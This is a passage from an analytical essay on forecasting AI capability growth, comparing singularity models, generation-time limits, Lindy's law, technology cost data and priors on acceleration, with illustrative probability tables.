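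Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out how a smooth prior near p = 1 affects the predicted date. In their model, new ideas arrive at random times and each one multiplies capability. Ideas arrive faster as capability grows. They proved that a singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so the randomness affects only when it happens. They then fitted a lognormal prior to a published estimate of r with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. This prior gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but the average wait is infinite.

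The average wait is infinite because the wait is inversely proportional to p − 1. At the starting pace that Li and colleagues assume, roughly one doubling in 4.5 months, the wait is 17 months at p = 1.39, 54 years at p = 1.01 and 540 years at p = 1.001. A smooth prior puts enough probability on values this close to 1 to make the average diverge. A forecaster who uses such a prior should report medians or the chance of a singularity by a given date, not an average date. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. If their prior also put 30% probability on p = 1, the chance of a singularity would fall from 74% to 52%, but the median wait if one happens would stay at 17.3 months.

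They also calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell p = 1 from p = 1.39. This observer knows the initial pace and that p has one of these two values, and sees every idea arrive. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas to keep the risk of error at 5%. By then, an average of 17.3 months have passed and only 1.7 remain. If each idea adds 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, and about ten months remain. To tell p = 1 from p = 1.05 when each idea doubles capability, the observer needs about 30 ideas by their formula, which amounts to a billionfold increase in capability. Real observers know much less, so when p is close to 1, the answer will depend mostly on the prior for a long time.

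### Growth between exponential and singular

A lump at p = 1 restores exponential growth, but acceleration without a singularity still has no place in the equation. Ord therefore replaces kA^p with an unknown function f, so that dA/dt = f(A). Raising A by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity.

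Growth is singular if this integral is finite, provided f stays positive as A increases. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If f(A) = A^p and A starts at 1, the integral is 1/(p − 1) when p is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

Superexponential growth only requires the growth rate f(A)/A to eventually exceed every fixed level, which is a weaker condition than reaching infinity in finite time. Ord's main counterexample is f(A) = A log A. Its growth rate, log A, rises without limit, but so slowly that the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which is doubly exponential. The number of digits in A grows exponentially, but A is finite on every date.

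A growth model without a singularity can grow faster than one with a singularity until A is extremely large. For example, if A starts at 10 and time is in years, A becomes infinite after about 98 years under dA/dt = A^1.01 but stays finite at all times under dA/dt = A log A. At the same level of A, the second model has the higher growth rate until A reaches about 10^281. The second model reaches that level in under six years, while the first reaches it only a few weeks before its singularity. Whether a model dA/dt = f(A) has a singularity depends on how f behaves at arbitrarily high levels of A, which may have no bearing on the levels AI could actually reach.

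Computer scientists studied equations like these long before the recent economic models. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, with V = e^W. When people do the research, W grows steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers do it, W grows at rate V, and both become infinite on the same date. Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it, so he tried functions that grow more slowly. V = W² still gave a singularity, but V = W gave only exponential growth, and he found the cases in between hard to analyse. By the blow-up condition, V = W^1.01 is enough for a singularity and V = W log W is not. According to Ord, Moravec had found this threshold by 2003. Ray Kurzweil preferred W log W to any power above 1,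 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord discusses whether this middle zone is too narrow to matter. A forecaster who doesn't know the form of f can give A log A its own probability, just as a prior can put a lump of probability on p = 1. Ord describes how this form could arise: if A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from each other's work, then total progress is proportional to A log A. He concedes that the zone is still narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of it.

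Researchers cannot tell from measurements over a short stretch which form is right. When they estimate p, they are measuring the elasticity of progress with respect to A, which is always p for a power law. For A log A it is 1 + 1/ln A, which falls slowly towards 1 as A grows. It equals 1.05 when A is about 485 million, so the study in the example could have been measuring either law. Twenty doublings later, the growth rate would have doubled under the power law and risen by 69% under A log A. Moving half of the 69% probability of singular growth to A log A would roughly halve the probability of a singularity but hardly change the forecast for the next few doublings.

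Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from returns measured over a limited period. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for a singularity, and a trend in the elasticity would also be useful. Rising growth rates alone are weak evidence. If monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is superexponential but never becomes infinite.

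### The same growth on another scale

The equation dA/dt = A log A describes ordinary exponential growth in log A, though it may seem contrived when written in terms of A. Substituting B = log A turns it into dB/dt = B. Which curve is simplest therefore depends on whether the forecaster measures A or its logarithm.

AI researchers use both kinds of scale. Suppose that Epoch's index behaves like the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Project guesses. One forecaster assigns 30% probability to exponential growth in effective compute, and another assigns 30% to exponential growth in the index. The first hypothesis implies that the index rises linearly, while the second implies that effective compute grows doubly exponentially. Yet both forecasters could defend their 30% by saying that exponential growth is simple.

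The choice of scale affects the odds even when exponential growth stays exponential. If capability is measured as A² instead of A, an exponent of p becomes (p + 1)/2, so the estimate of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes 1.025 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A forecaster who again uses a uniform prior from 0 to 2 finds odds of 14 to 1 for exponential growth instead of 7 to 1. To keep the odds the same, the forecaster would have to narrow the prior to run from 0.5 to 1.5, and few people would think to do that.

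Singularities depend less on the choice of scale, because taking a logarithm cannot remove them, as with Moravec's W and V. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. Forecasters who disagree about which of several similar measures to use can still agree on the probability of a singularity, but not of exponential growth.

This fails when one of the measures has a maximum, such as a success rate that reaches 100% when the time horizon becomes infinite. Ord calls such cases "coordinate singularities," a term from physics. In the first mathematical description of a black hole, a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this was due only to the choice of coordinates. Software efficiency may raise the same problem. Even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI system good at work whose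 quality nobody can check automatically, so a singularity in efficiency need not be a singularity in ability.

### Improvements that arrive in cycles

In all the differential equations above, every improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next one. Real AI systems improve in cycles, because developers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and deploy that system before the improvement can help with research. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time and argues that it matters more than how much each cycle achieves.

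If every cycle takes equally long, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation gives infinite capability after one unit of time. If A instead grows in steps one unit apart, its first values are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still doubly exponential growth, but A has only reached 2 when the continuous version becomes infinite.

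Ord proves that growth in steps is singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains add up to infinity. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose, for example, that the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. These times have no finite total, so there is no singularity, even though A goes from 1 to over 10^600 in about two years. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, but it comes after a century, and halfway there A has risen only from 1 to about 70.

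A more realistic example has cycles of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, each of which doubles capability. If the cycles keep halving, as in Solomonoff's example, infinitely many of them finish within 48 months. If the cycles have a minimum length, growth becomes exponential once they reach it.

| Shortest possible cycle | Growth once cycles reach it | Months until capability has risen a billionfold |
|---|---|---|
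| 3 months | 16-fold a year | 123 |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold a year | 72 |
| 1 week | About 20-fold a month | 53 |
| 1 day | 128-fold a week | 49 |
| No minimum | Infinite by month 48 | 48 |

With a floor of one day, the billionfold increase comes less than a month later than with no floor. Past data would not reveal the floor in advance. Growth with a one-month floor is identical to growth with no floor until month 46.5, only a month and a half before the singularity in the version without a floor.

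This also limits what forecasters can learn from doubling times, which depend on both the length of a cycle and the size of its gain. If every cycle takes three months but achieves more than the last, doubling times shrink towards zero without any singularity. So if METR's doubling times really are shrinking, that is evidence of superexponential growth, but not of a singularity.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result without steps. In their version, today's research labour depends on the AI systems that existed some months ago, because deployment takes time. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months, which is again doubly exponential growth. They point out that the proof does not cover systems in which some feedback is instantaneous.

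### How short can a cycle get?

The blow-up condition and the result about cycles are mathematical and hold whatever happens in AI, but the claim that generation times have a floor is Ord's judgement about engineering. He notes that possible feedback loops could take decades (a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology), months (a better training process) or seconds (changes to the software around a model). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if everything else stays the same.

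Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly finds the shortest time lags in the software loop and the longest in chip production. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the software loop. Better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, and Eth and Davidson think this could continue and let progress keep accelerating. As Ord reads them, they do not claim that it could go on indefinitely.

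So the disagreement is about how long the shortest cycle is, not whether a minimum exists. Every cycle needs some computation, which takes time, so it is hard to see how a cycle could be instantaneous. But this only rules out a literal singularity, which hardly anyone expected. Whether the minimum is a day or three months matters much more, and Ord doesn't estimate it.

Even with a floor, growth eventually becomes exponential only if each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but does not derive it. If the gain per cycle follows a power law in capability A, the exponent must be exactly 1, which is another knife-edge condition. Growth is superexponential if the gain is proportional to A^1.1, and eventually slower than any exponential if it is proportional to A^0.9. A forecaster who accepts the floor can therefore rule out a true singularity and still be unsure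 how much probability to give exponential growth.

The probability of a singularity is also a poor substitute for the probability of an intelligence explosion, because an explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, doesn't require anything to become infinite. In the table above, the doubling time falls from two years to three months once cycles reach the longest floor, which is fast enough to count as an explosion. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of growth. If it only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year.

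Some of Ord's equations produce explosive growth, but his own forecast is more cautious. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, Ord finds an intelligence explosion from recursive self-improvement credible but thinks it probably won't happen. The equations alone cannot justify that forecast, because they do not determine how strong the returns to AI research are or how short the cycles can become. Cycle length can at least be measured, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

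## What could set the weights instead of simplicity?

A forecaster who distrusts simplicity still has to assign each growth model a weight. In the debate over economic history, Garfinkel weighed historians' narratives against simplicity. The maximum-entropy rule assumes the constant average growth it was supposed to justify. Other approaches base the weights on how long the trend has lasted, how other technologies improved, how many chances an event has had to happen, or which claim needs the strongest proof.

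### How long has the trend lasted?

If nobody understands what drives a trend, Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) recommends Lindy's law, under which a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. Alexander is responding to people who dismiss forecasts of powerful AI because every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, as people often do. He accepts that this happens but objects that it gives no date for the slowdown.

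The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III published the usual formula in 1993. For a trend that is a years old,

P(it lasts at least t more years) = a / (a + t).

Gott assumed that an observer is equally likely to encounter the trend at any point in its life. The observer then has a 50% chance of encountering it in its first half, when it has at least as much time ahead as behind. The same reasoning works for any other fraction.

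Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. The formula gives it a 50% chance of lasting seven more years and a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two. The 95% range for its remaining life runs from about two months to 273 years. (Seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because very long lifetimes keep too much probability.)

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and by that rule 2019 may be too early a start. METR's time horizons have a kink around the start of 2024, and Anthropic's internal scores began to rise faster around October 2025.

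| Start of the present trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (GPT-1) | 8 years | 20% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Early 2024 | About 2 years | 50% |
| October 2025 | 7 months | 77% |

The formula also doesn't determine what happens when the trend ends. Alexander uses it to argue against people who predict a plateau, but a switch to faster growth would end the current trend too.

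Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argued that Gott's reasoning does not support such forecasts at all. An observer who knows only that something is in progress can be anywhere in its life, but once the observer learns its age, the forecast depends on a prior over how common different lifetimes are. *How to Select Observers* (2020) shows that Gott's formula requires a prior on the total lifetime T proportional to 1/T². Under that prior, half of all trends that reach 10 years also reach 20, and a tenth reach 100. A radioactive atom, by contrast, has a 50% chance of lasting another half-life however long it has already survived.

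Caves uses baseball to illustrate the problem. In 1996, Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, but the chance is 26% if all 30 teams are equally likely to win each year. They did win in 2005, though one result is little evidence of which method is better. Caves concluded that the rule is suitable only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. AI progress has identifiable time scales, because companies cannot keep increasing their spending at the present rate indefinitely, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the boost from reinforcement learning would fade in 2026 or 2027.

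Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than using Lindy's law. He says forecasters who model data centres and research in detail expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years. He thinks anyone who predicts a plateau should either present such a model or explain why Lindy's law does not apply.

A general rule that exponentials continue ignores causes that a forecaster may know about. Falling birth rates, for example, ended the accelerating trend in world population. In 2009, someone who extrapolated Spain's past economic growth would have been badly wrong about the next ten years. Alexander's examples of forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early include United Nations birth-rate projections, solar power forecasts and Ge and colleagues' plateau forecast. He chose them because they were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

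The best defence of the rule is that people see existing obstacles more easily than future ways around them. When one source of progress runs out, another often replaces it, but the replacement may not arrive in time. In Alexander's example of the airspeed record, engineers moved through three or four generations of engines, and then the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation.

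### How have other technologies improved?

Data on other technologies can replace the assumption about lifetimes. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of costs for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each of six proposed laws to the data up to some past year and then checked its forecasts for later years, a method called hindcasting. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, did nearly as well because production usually grew exponentially too.

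Nagy and colleagues' comparison of six laws provides evidence for simplicity that the success of Newton's laws could not. One law combined time and cumulative production and fitted past data well, but it predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Another law with an extra variable predicted less well than simpler ones over long periods. However, none of the six was an S-curve or a self-accelerating curve, so the study did not test exponential growth against the alternatives that matter most for takeoff.

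Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar collection to estimate how large forecast errors should be. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + noise.

Each year's surprise permanently shifts the level from which later progress continues. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, and the analyst estimates μ from m years of changes, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly

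K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future surprises and the second from error in the estimated rate. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had records long enough to check. Some trends broke, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting useless.

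Applying this to METR's data gives a surprising result. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, K is about 77% of a year's progress. With seven years of data, the standard deviation five years ahead is

0.77 × √(5 + 25/7) ≈ 2.3 years' worth of progress.

Moss's exponential trend is about 1.5 years of progress short of a 125-year time horizon in January 2031. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that the horizon is above 125 years by then is about 25%, or 9% with half as much noise. The earlier calculation, which used Moss's own interval, gave 0.2% for the same exponential. How an analyst models departures from the trend can therefore matter nearly as much as whether the trend bends. The 25% is rough because AI time horizons grow about sevenfold a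 year, far faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's data.

Neither study measured how long exponential improvement lasts before it stops. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 points. The two researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record. This made sense for their purpose, but it could have excluded a technology that improved for five years and then stalled for fifteen. A forecaster who has seen only the first five years would want to know how often improvement stalls like this.

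### Do smooth trends hide S-curves?

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, argue that S-curves describe single products or short periods, while whole fields of technology improve exponentially over the long run. They cite studies in which the levelling-off affected only particular firms or proved temporary. Their estimates cover 1,757 fields, with improvement rates from 1.9% to 228.8% a year, and most of the fastest fields involve software. But researchers had directly measured performance in only about 30 fields. Singh and colleagues inferred the other rates from patents by assuming exponential growth, so those rates are not independent evidence that growth is exponential.

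*The real cost of sequencing* describes the exponential trends in computing as many overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation. This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' account as long as new curves keep appearing. The disagreement is about whether they will. Looking at Farmer and Lafond's cost series does not resolve it, because a series that flattens near its end could be an S-curve or a noisy exponential. Falling input prices can also keep costs declining when the technology itself is improving more slowly.

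Some evidence suggests that the S-curves in AI research are getting shorter. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracked the number of active research ideas over 36 years of computer science. The number rose along S-curves after AlexNet (an image-recognition system), the Transformer (the design behind most language models) and large language models. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the later cycles levelled off sooner and declined more sharply. According to the paper, the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. Fewer ideas also need not mean slower growth in capability, because a field can make fast progress by pursuing a few good ones.

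The choice of reference class can also affect whether a forecast favors acceleration. The full set of technologies supports a roughly constant rate, with a hint of slowing after a decade. Nagy and colleagues mention other work in which information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may hold only over short periods. A forecaster who classes AI with information technology will therefore give more weight to acceleration than one who classes it with chemicals and household appliances. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, a limitation that applies whichever class the forecaster chooses.

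### Counting the chances that have passed

Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors estimates the chance of an event that has never happened. He used it to forecast artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. The method ignores most of what is known about AI. It treats the time since research began as a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability of success, and starts from a guess f for the first trial. After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is

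1 / (1/f + n),

and the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

Suppose that each year since 1956 is a trial and f is 1/300. After 65 failures, through 2020, the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 16/380, or 4.2%. The chance is 8.9% if f is 1/100 and 1.5% if f is 1/1,000.

If f is 1, the second formula becomes m/(n + m), which is Gott's rule for the chance that a trend ends within m years. Davidson's method therefore differs from the duration rule only by adding an opinion about how rare the event is. The number of failures dominates the forecast when f is large, but seven failures hardly change it when f is 1/300.

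The same method can forecast a lasting acceleration in AI progress. The trials in the table are either years or doublings of the time horizon, starting in 2019. The table assumes that seven years and 13 doublings have passed without success, and that the next four years will contain 11 doublings, based on Moss's figure of 4.3 months per doubling.

| First-trial probability f | Each year is a trial | Each doubling is a trial |
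|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 20% | 33% |
| 1/50 | 7% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The first-trial probability, f, has the largest effect, and forecasters have to get it from another source, usually a reference class of similar events. The choice of trial also affects the result, as it did in the forecasts from economic history. Forecasters can reduce this effect by choosing a separate f for each kind of trial, because a value that seems reasonable for a year may be too high for a doubling that takes four months.

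The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a success. The table assumes that the 2024 speed-up was not the start of a lasting acceleration. If any clear increase in the growth rate counts, 2024 was a success. With s past successes in n trials, the probability of success in the next trial is (1 + s)/(1/f + n), so counting 2024 doubles the probability for every value of f. Counting the speed-up at Anthropic as a second success triples the original probability.

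A deeper problem is the assumption that all trials are alike. If AI systems take over more of the research, acceleration may be much more likely in 2028 than it was in 2020. A forecaster can't estimate that difference by counting past failures.

### Is acceleration an extraordinary claim?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that self-improving AI will sustain exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence until it far surpasses humans. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low prior probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

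He doesn't give a number, but if the prior probability of acceleration were 1%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as probable with acceleration as without it to reach even odds. In the earlier example of a line and a curve, a bend two standard deviations from zero favoured the curve by at most 7.4 to 1. Evidence that strong would raise the probability of acceleration from 1% to only 7%.

Thorstad has four further reasons for doubt:

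- Ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and companies sustained Moore's law only by spending far more on research.
- One bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest does not speed up, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast.
- Physical limits, such as heat in densely packed chips, restrict further growth.
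- Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other measures of performance.

The last argument depends on the choice of scale, as in Ord's chess example. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to propose other measures that grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is one such measure, but a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean a proportional increase in intelligence.

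His argument also risks double counting. If fast growth starts with a low probability because ideas usually get harder to find and bottlenecks usually appear, a forecaster should not lower the probability again for the same reasons. The returns parameter r already includes the difficulty of finding ideas, so combining a low prior on acceleration with a pessimistic estimate of r could count that difficulty twice.

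The main reply is that acceleration need not last long. In the comments on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, one reader saw no reason why an intelligence explosion would have to last more than a few days. The answer was that a short acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a fundamental break in human history. The reader responded that the break would come when humans were no longer the most intelligent agents and lost control of their future, even if growth slowed soon afterwards.

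How long the acceleration must last depends on how much growth is needed. Thorstad cites defenders who want machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people, which would take about seven to ten doublings. Even at r = 0.8, a very fast start can raise software efficiency a thousandfold within one to two years, so that gain does not require lasting acceleration. Thorstad could answer that software a thousand times as efficient is not a thousand times as intelligent. The possibility of a fast start therefore better supports the claim that years of AI progress could fit into months than the claim that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. The first claim is weaker, so it deserves a higher prior.

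Another commenter questioned whether the claim is extraordinary, since Roodman found hyperbolic growth over thousands of years. If that pattern is real, more acceleration is an ordinary prediction. But the evidence for it before 1700 is poor, and growth since the 1960s has not followed it. Whether the claim seems extraordinary depends on which period a forecaster treats as normal, so this approach needs a reference class too.

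Thorstad and Alexander place the burden of proof on different people, but for the next few years they could both be right. Predictions of an imminent plateau and of an explosion could both require an argument, which would leave continued growth as the default. Over longer periods, the two positions conflict. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has a 41% chance of lasting another ten years. If it did, at a doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizon would grow about 250 million-fold, and Thorstad considers sustained exponential growth extraordinary too.

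### Will the trend bend upwards, continue or flatten?

The table compares the rules on one forecast, the chance of a 125-year time horizon before January 2031. With Moss's data, that chance was about 0.2% under the exponential trend, 84% under the quadratic and almost zero under the S-curve. The table uses the quadratic for an upward bend, except in the row for past technologies, which uses the random walk. Under the simplicity prior, each extra parameter halves a model's weight, so the exponential gets 57%, the quadratic 29% and the S-curve 14%. Under the duration rule, a change within four years is equally likely to be up or down.

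| Source of the weights | Most favoured course | Weight on an upward bend | Chance of a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Continue | 29% | 24% |
| Duration, counted from 2019 | Continue | 18% | 15% |
| Duration, counted from 2024 | Change, in either direction | 33% | 28% |
| Past technologies | Continue, with large errors | None assigned | 9% to 25% |
| Trials, with f = 1/50 a year | No lasting acceleration | 7% | 6% |
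| Burden of proof, starting at 1% | No lasting acceleration | 1% | 1% |

These figures are rough. Most are probably too high, because Moss's quadratic is already accelerating, whereas a future bend would have less time to take effect. The last row also applies Thorstad's argument to a milder acceleration than the one he criticises.

The simplicity prior is not the most cautious choice here. It gives an upward bend more weight than most of the other rules. It also ranks flattening last, because an S-curve needs the most parameters, even though everyone agrees growth must eventually flatten. The duration rule gives flattening and acceleration equal weight only because the table splits the probability evenly. A forecaster who knows that computing budgets are close to their limits, or that AI is taking over research, should change that split.

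The record of past technologies is the only one of these approaches whose forecasts have been tested on a large scale. It is the best starting point for the next few years, and it supports continued exponential growth with much wider errors than a fitted line suggests. It is a weaker guide to the period after AI automates AI research, because none of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied automated its own improvement.
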